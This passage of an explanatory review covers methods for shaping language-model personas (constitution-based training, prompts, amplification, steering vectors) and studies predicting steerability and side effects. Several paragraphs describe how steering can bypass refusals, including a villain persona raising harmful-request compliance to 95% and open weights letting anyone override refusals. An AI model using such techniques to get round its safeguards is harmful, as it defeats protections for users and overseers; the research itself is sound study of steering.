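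Each persona had a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One of the humorous assistant's statements is about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics. With the constitution in its system prompt, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of requests in character. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. Preference learning then made the small model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own.

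In the next phase, the small model generated its own training material by writing 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a long encyclopedia entry about itself, and holding 2,000 conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 texts, which added details that the constitution did not contain. Both phases used LoRA, so the full set of weights did not have to change.

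The researchers used a system prompt that offered the model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge inferred the choice from the answer, so the test didn't rely on the models' descriptions of themselves. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers ranked about 150 traits for each model and persona. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the same constitution gave different models similar characters. But the judge was also GLM 4.5 Air, which might recognise traits most easily when a model expresses them as GLM does.

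Maiya and colleagues report that the trained personas resisted attempts to break character better than personas created with system prompts or activation steering, and that their models lost little or no general ability. That resistance would be useful for a public chatbot whose users test its limits. A trained persona would also survive a fault like the one that removed Paul from his system prompt.

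The method still depends on prompting, because the larger model learned each character from a constitution in its system prompt. Training makes a persona last longer, but it cannot teach a behaviour that the larger model fails to produce. To train a persona that makes believable arithmetic mistakes, a developer might need real pupils' work instead. A trained persona is also slower to revise, because changing "humorous" to "dry" requires new examples and another training run rather than a few seconds of editing a prompt. Training is therefore most worthwhile for a stable persona that many people will use, and least worthwhile for a simulation with a thousand different respondents.

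### Choosing a method

Few studies directly compare fine-tuning with other methods. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompts. The table below therefore draws on experiments with different models and targets, and its entries on strength are only rough guides.

| Method | Access needed | Strength | Precision | Main side effects |
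|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Chat window | Often strong, but weak against some trained habits | Can specify broad traits and exact words | Sensitivity to wording, fading in long conversations |
| Amplified system prompt | Logits, about twice the computation | Adjustable, and often stronger than the prompt alone | Depends on the prompt; formatting suffers at high strength | Refusal of relevant requests, loss of accuracy |
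| Steering vector | Activations and example texts | Adjustable, and similar to prompts on broad traits | Poor for exact words unless trained | Less relevant answers at high strength |
| Further training | Weights, training data and computing time | Lasting, with good resistance to attempts to break character | Depends on the examples | Less varied or exaggerated personas, slow revision |

For most people, the first thing to try is a better prompt, with examples if they help. If the prompt works but its effect is too weak, moderate amplification is a natural next step on an open model. A steering vector suits a general change of manner, particularly when it is easier to collect good examples than to write a description.

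Someone using a commercial chatbot can usually change only the prompt. This frustrates a teacher who wants a less capable simulated pupil, but it also stops people from using amplification and steering vectors to override the model's refusals. Releasing a model's weights removes that protection, since anyone with suitable hardware can then use every method in the table.

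## Why is steerability hard to predict in advance?

Choosing a steering method would be easier if developers could tell in advance whether it will work. They might predict this from a description of the target alone, such as the word "impolite", or from measurements of the unsteered model, including its internal states. They could also start steering and use the first few tokens of the answer to predict how the rest will turn out. Later predictions can use more information but save less work.

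### What the name of a trait reveals

Traits that sound equally simple can respond very differently to the same method. *DIAL* (2026) introduces a steering method with adjustable strength and includes a test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for five of the seven traits tested, each averaged over 200 answers.

| Trait | No steering | System prompt | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
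|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 24.4 |
| Impolite | 0.0 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 87.7 |
| Humorous | 0.1 | 96.1 | 10.1 | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| Sycophantic | 4.3 | 86.7 | 6.5 | 41.0 | 91.6 |
| Optimistic | 67.9 | 97.7 | 82.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |

Without steering, the model was practically never evil, impolite or humorous. A system prompt raised the humour score to 96.1 and the impoliteness score to 51.7, but the evil score stayed at zero. A developer might have guessed that evil would be the hardest to elicit, because post-training discourages it, but would have found it much harder to guess that impoliteness would end up about halfway.

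*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested steering vectors in two open models, with about 8 and 20 billion parameters. Exaggerated styles responded best in both, and "hyperbolic" came first each time, with gains of 42.3 and 45.5 points, so a trait's description has some predictive value. But the success of humour steering in the smaller model would have been a poor guide to the larger one, where it lowered the humour score by 27.4 points. These figures average over all the layers tested, including some where a vector may do little good, so a well-chosen layer might have worked better.

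### Predicting persona effects within one model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested how much measurements can add. Their prompts contained a one-line persona, such as "You accept moderate risk", a situation, and two options, A and B. They changed one attribute of the persona at a time and calculated how far the log odds of A against B moved:

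effect = (log odds of A with one value) − (log odds of A with the other value)

If the log odds on a question are 1.2 for a persona who seeks risk and −0.3 for one who avoids it, the effect of risk tolerance on that question is 1.5.

The experiment covered 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and hobbies. It used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained version of it. The researchers wanted to predict the effects in the post-trained model from those in the base model, using a multiplier called a gain:

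predicted effect after training = gain × effect in the base model

The simplest version uses a single gain, which assumes that post-training strengthens or weakens all persona effects by the same factor. The more detailed version has 171 gains, one for each attribute in each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgements). Suppose that training raises the effect of risk tolerance from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowers the effect of gender from 0.4 to 0.2. The separate gains are 3 and 0.5, and no single gain fits both. Similarly, supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and kind of question, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds.

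Zhou and colleagues fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They scored the predictions by

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared effects)

with weights that balance the types of attribute and question. Predicting no effect at all scores 0%, and perfect prediction scores 100%. The last column of the table shows how well the effects in a different post-trained model predicted those in the target model, after fitting one multiplier.

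| Model | Own base model, single gain | Added by separate gains (points) | Another model's effects (median of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 63.7% | 0.1 | 47.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 78.7% | 0.0 | 46.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 62.4% | 3.1 | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 76.6% | 1.2 | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 72.8% | 0.9 | 47.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.4% | 1.1 | 47.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 71.5% | 2.1 | 49.1% |

Someone who can measure the base model can therefore predict persona effects fairly well. Most of this predictive success comes from the single gain. After correction for fitting uncertainty and multiple comparisons, the separate gains helped significantly only in OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5.

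The predictions are still rough for any one answer. In OLMo 3, the separate gains reduced the typical error from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds, while the typical effect was 1.72. If the prediction is a probability of 50%, an error of 1.01 means the true value is about 27% or 73%.

In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning and preference learning changed the effects by similar total amounts. Compared with predicting no change, scaling all the effects by the best single factor left 97% of the error for supervised fine-tuning, but only 27% for preference learning. Preference learning seems mainly to have changed the strength of the effects, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed which attributes mattered more. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 showed the same contrast, but more weakly.

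### Why the pattern does not carry over

Zhou and colleagues applied the 171 gains from one model pair to another, adjusting only their overall strength. In 40 of the 42 possible combinations, the transferred gains predicted worse than a single gain fitted to the target model, and the difference was significant in 29. A more flexible method, which could also shrink the differences between the transferred gains, avoided these losses but improved on the single gain by a median of only 0.03 points.

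Two sets of gains can look almost identical and still transfer badly. Suppose one model has gains of 1.1 for religion and 0.9 for gender, while another has 0.9 and 1.1. Their similarity, measured without subtracting the averages, is about 0.98 because all four numbers are close to 1. But on each attribute, one model is above the average of 1 and the other is below it. If both attributes have the same effect in the base model, using the first model's gains for the second produces about four times the squared error of using a gain of 1 for both attributes.

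Real gains followed much the same pattern when the researchers changed both the wording of the prompt and its examples. The similarity between the old and new gains was 0.97 to 0.99, but only 0.15 to 0.63 after the averages were subtracted.

Changing only the wording affected the two models differently. In Qwen 3, the effects measured with the old wording accounted for only 28% of those measured with the new wording. Scaling the old effects by a single multiplier raised this to 81%, so the new wording had mostly changed the strength of the effects. In OLMo 3, the old effects accounted for 70% with or without a single multiplier, and fitting separate multipliers raised this to 75%, so the wording had changed the relative importance of the attributes. Someone who had seen only one of these models would have expected the wrong kind of change in the other.

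Old gains often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt changed. For a set of 16 psychological traits, values and emotions, gains also carried over between personas from five countries in all five models tested. But a new prompt can require many new measurements. The researchers' recommended update worked reliably with 64 questions per attribute, which takes about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models.

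An attribute can also lose most of its effect inside a longer description. When Zhou and colleagues put an attribute into a full persona profile, its effect on the base models was only 2% to 10% of what it had been alone. Testing "accepts moderate risk" by itself would therefore greatly overestimate the phrase's effect in a detailed character sketch. The experiment does not show whether the other details competed with the attribute or the length of the prompt diluted it.

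### A stronger response can be a worse match

A developer might avoid some of this work by choosing the model that reacts most strongly to personas. Zhou and colleagues compared this strategy with choosing the model that best matched American survey respondents on a separate set of questions. In six of eight comparisons, the more responsive version of a model was worse at predicting people's answers. The largest loss was 1.41, in Qwen 2.5, which means the responsive version typically gave the respondents' answers about a quarter of the probability that the other version did.

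The more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so responsiveness may not have caused the poor fit. Overconfidence explains most of it. The researchers divided each model's log odds by one number, fitted to human answers, which makes the probabilities less extreme. After that, choosing the more responsive version worsened the fit by at most 0.005 in any comparison.

This correction cannot change which of two groups a model predicts is more likely to agree with a statement. In a separate test, the models got the direction of the difference between groups right in only 57% to 70% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. The word "conservative" can therefore shift a model's answer strongly, and with suitable confidence, but in the wrong direction.

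### Clues in the activations

The example texts a developer collects to build a steering vector also offer clues to how reliably it will work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B chat. Vectors worked more reliably when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour lay far apart along the vector. Braun also tried seven types of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with the others.

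Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = (length of the steering vector)² / (variance with the trait + variance without it)

The cheerfulness vector in the earlier example was (3, 0), so its squared length is 9. If the two variances add up to 9, the ratio is 1. If the activations are more scattered and the variances add up to 36, the ratio is 0.25, and the vector is more likely to steer the model poorly.

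Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the rate at which the log odds of the target answer rise with steering strength. Its correlation with the ratio was 0.76, so the ratio accounted for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers.

To find out why the ratio works, the researchers generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the trait. The ratio was higher when the calculated vector was closer to that direction (a correlation of 0.91), and it depended much less on how many unrelated features were active. A low ratio may therefore be a sign that the examples have captured something other than the intended trait. However, the evidence from real models is only correlational and comes entirely from multiple-choice questions.

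### Forecasting side effects

Even a vector that produces the intended trait may change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) investigated this with 67 behaviours in three open models. They found vectors that reliably changed the target behaviour for only 47 to 52 of the 67, depending on the model. They then steered with each of these vectors and had a judge model score all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

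Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A single trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of their variation. For instance, a developer who steers towards initiative should expect longer explanations and less concision.

Developers often check for side effects by measuring how similar two steering vectors are. This assumes that if steering towards A increases B, then steering towards B increases A. The assumption failed for 18% to 26% of pairs with significant effects in both directions. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the direction for refusal did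 not predict a vector's effect on refusals, so low similarity to that direction is no evidence that a vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues' own method needs only ordinary, unsteered answers. It learns a map W from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later, and a probe r that recognises each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

forecast = (W v) · r

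A positive result predicts that the behaviour will increase, and a negative one that it will decrease. For the tenth of side effects that it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The method was less accurate at ranking how strongly the other behaviours would change under a new steering vector. Its forecasts correlated with the measured rankings at 0.35 to 0.39, while repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.91. Comparing written descriptions of the behaviours gave correlations of only 0.07 to 0.10, so the descriptions contain little information about which side effects a model will show.

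### Watching the first tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict the outcome of steering after it has begun. They created ASTEER, a dataset of 1.4 million answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge model sorted the answers into three groups: those that lacked the concept because steering was too weak, those that expressed it while still answering the prompt, and those that became incoherent because steering was too strong.

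Overall success rates ranged from 10.7% to 23.2%, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates include every strength tested, most of which are wrong for any given concept, so they greatly understate what a vector can do at a well-chosen strength. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The best strength and the width of the useful range varied widely between concepts, and less between prompts.

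A description of the target behavior did help a little in predicting whether steering would work. In Gemma 2 2B, with vectors calculated from averages, steering succeeded in 12.2% of attempts for surface features such as capital letters, 29.7% for ways of writing such as asking a clarifying question, and 27.0% for personas and topics. The other models and vectors showed a similar gap, which fits the earlier finding that vectors are poor at producing exact words.

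Fan and colleagues' predictor, SteerBoost, has the model generate up to six tokens with steering, then runs the same tokens through the model without steering and compares the activations at several layers. Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the steering vector. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these differences to predict which of the three outcomes will follow.

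The researchers scored SteerBoost's predictions by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases that the classifier finds. With vectors calculated from averages, SteerBoost scored about 0.8 on new prompts for familiar concepts and about 0.7 on 30 concepts it had never seen. It identified 87% to 93% of incoherent answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as steering that was too weak.

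The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the information that the classifier used with these vectors. A classifier given only the steering strength and the vector's length did poorly, scoring between 0.50 and 0.64 on unseen concepts. The response of the activations therefore carries information beyond those two settings.

This reduces the computation needed to find a good steering strength. SteerBoost ranks the possible strengths, and the model writes full answers only for the most promising ones. With up to 20 full answers per prompt, this reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. SteerBoost makes testing faster, but the developer still has to build the vector and start steering to get a forecast.

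### When the outcome is still open

A forecast may also fail because the model can behave differently each time it answers the same prompt. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models and checked, for example, whether the model refused a request. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. The true share is probably higher, because an outcome with a 5% probability is absent from ten samples about 60% of the time.

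In one example, the model complied in 70% of continuations when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to", but in 40% when it began with "Alright, so I need to". Each figure comes from only ten continuations, so the difference could easily be chance. The broader result, that the best possible forecast for many prompts is a probability, doesn't depend on this example.

Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's eventual behaviour from its activations partway through the reasoning. The probes identified the more likely behaviour in 64% to 91% of cases. Probes trained on finished answers made much worse predictions, even though they learned to recognise the same behaviours. Since developers usually build steering vectors from finished text, a vector may represent how a behaviour appears in text rather than the state that leads to it.

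The researchers also used their probes to steer, by sampling several possible next sentences and keeping the one after which the target behaviour seemed most likely. This caused almost no loss of quality, and with one model it worked on two datasets where activation steering had failed.

### Testing the suspected causes

A model's training prior is not directly visible, so it is hard to know how strong a prompt has to be. Behaviours with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.0001% would both look like zero in 200 answers, but raising the rarer one to 50% takes twice the shift in log odds as raising the other. This could explain why humour, impoliteness and evil started at the same score and ended with such different ones. Zhou and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since measuring log odds in the base model made the effects of personas much easier to predict. But a hidden prior cannot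 be the whole explanation, because rewording a prompt changed the relative importance of attributes in OLMo 3 even though it left the model's weights unchanged.

Non-linear effects matter less than they first seem to. In *DIAL*, doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 raised the humour score from 10.1 to 97.0. If the scores are treated as probabilities, most of this jump comes from the scale, because the log odds rose by about 4.7 between strengths 0 and 0.5 and by 5.7 between 0.5 and 1. Ong and colleagues likewise found only small departures from a straight line at strengths that kept the text intact. Beyond that range the effects are non-linear, as in ASTEER, where success rose and then fell.

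Braun suspects a different kind of non-linearity, in which the model does not represent a behaviour as a single direction, so no vector can capture it well. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data, by contrast, the trait did have a single direction, but noisy examples could produce a vector that missed it. Better examples could fix that, whereas the problem Braun suspects would require a different method. The correlations in real models fit both explanations.

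There is good evidence that the effect of steering toward a target depends on the prompt. Gilg and colleagues added the same preference vector at the same strength under two personas. The model complied with 95% of harmful requests as a villain and 45% as the default assistant. In open-ended conversation, the vector made the villain crueller but left the assistant at the bottom of the scale for evil, so no single number could describe its effect. This dependence is weaker in some settings, since persona effects carried over well between countries, and prompts mattered less than concepts in ASTEER.

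The same model can seem more or less steerable depending on the measure used. Multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to free text, and a chatbot's general popularity barely predicts how well it plays villains. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* also reports that the effect of a persona varied with both the model and the measure. Zhou and colleagues predicted choices between two options, and Bhattarai and Alhanai predicted multiple-choice answers, so neither study shows that the same signs would predict how a persona writes. Cheng and colleagues' guarantees also cover only the kinds of requests sampled.

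Nor does a model's maker settle the matter. Two Claude models were at nearly opposite ends of the comparison of drift in coding sessions.

### How much can be learned

Much of the variation in steerability follows learnable patterns. A simple ratio accounts for more than half of the differences in how well steering vectors work, one trade-off accounts for most of the variation in side effects, and SteerBoost identifies likely failures for concepts that were not in its training data. These results come from different models and methods, so they are unlikely to all be accidents of one experiment. They suggest that steering seems unpredictable mainly because developers rarely take the right measurements first.

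Steerability is hard to predict in advance because the necessary measurements are hard to get. SteerBoost needs a vector and a few steered tokens, and Ong and colleagues' method needs at least 1,288 scored answers from the model in question. Zhou and colleagues' predictions require the base model, which companies often don't release. Someone with only a chat window can't use any of these methods and has to test the prompt instead. The studies also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the patterns hold in the largest models.

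Braun describes predicting steerability from a qualitative description alone as a long-term aspiration. A catalogue of past measurements might be a more practical substitute. When Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of a new vector by copying those of the most similar vector already measured in the same model, the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.52, higher than with their own method. But building that catalogue took about 128,000 steered answers for each model.
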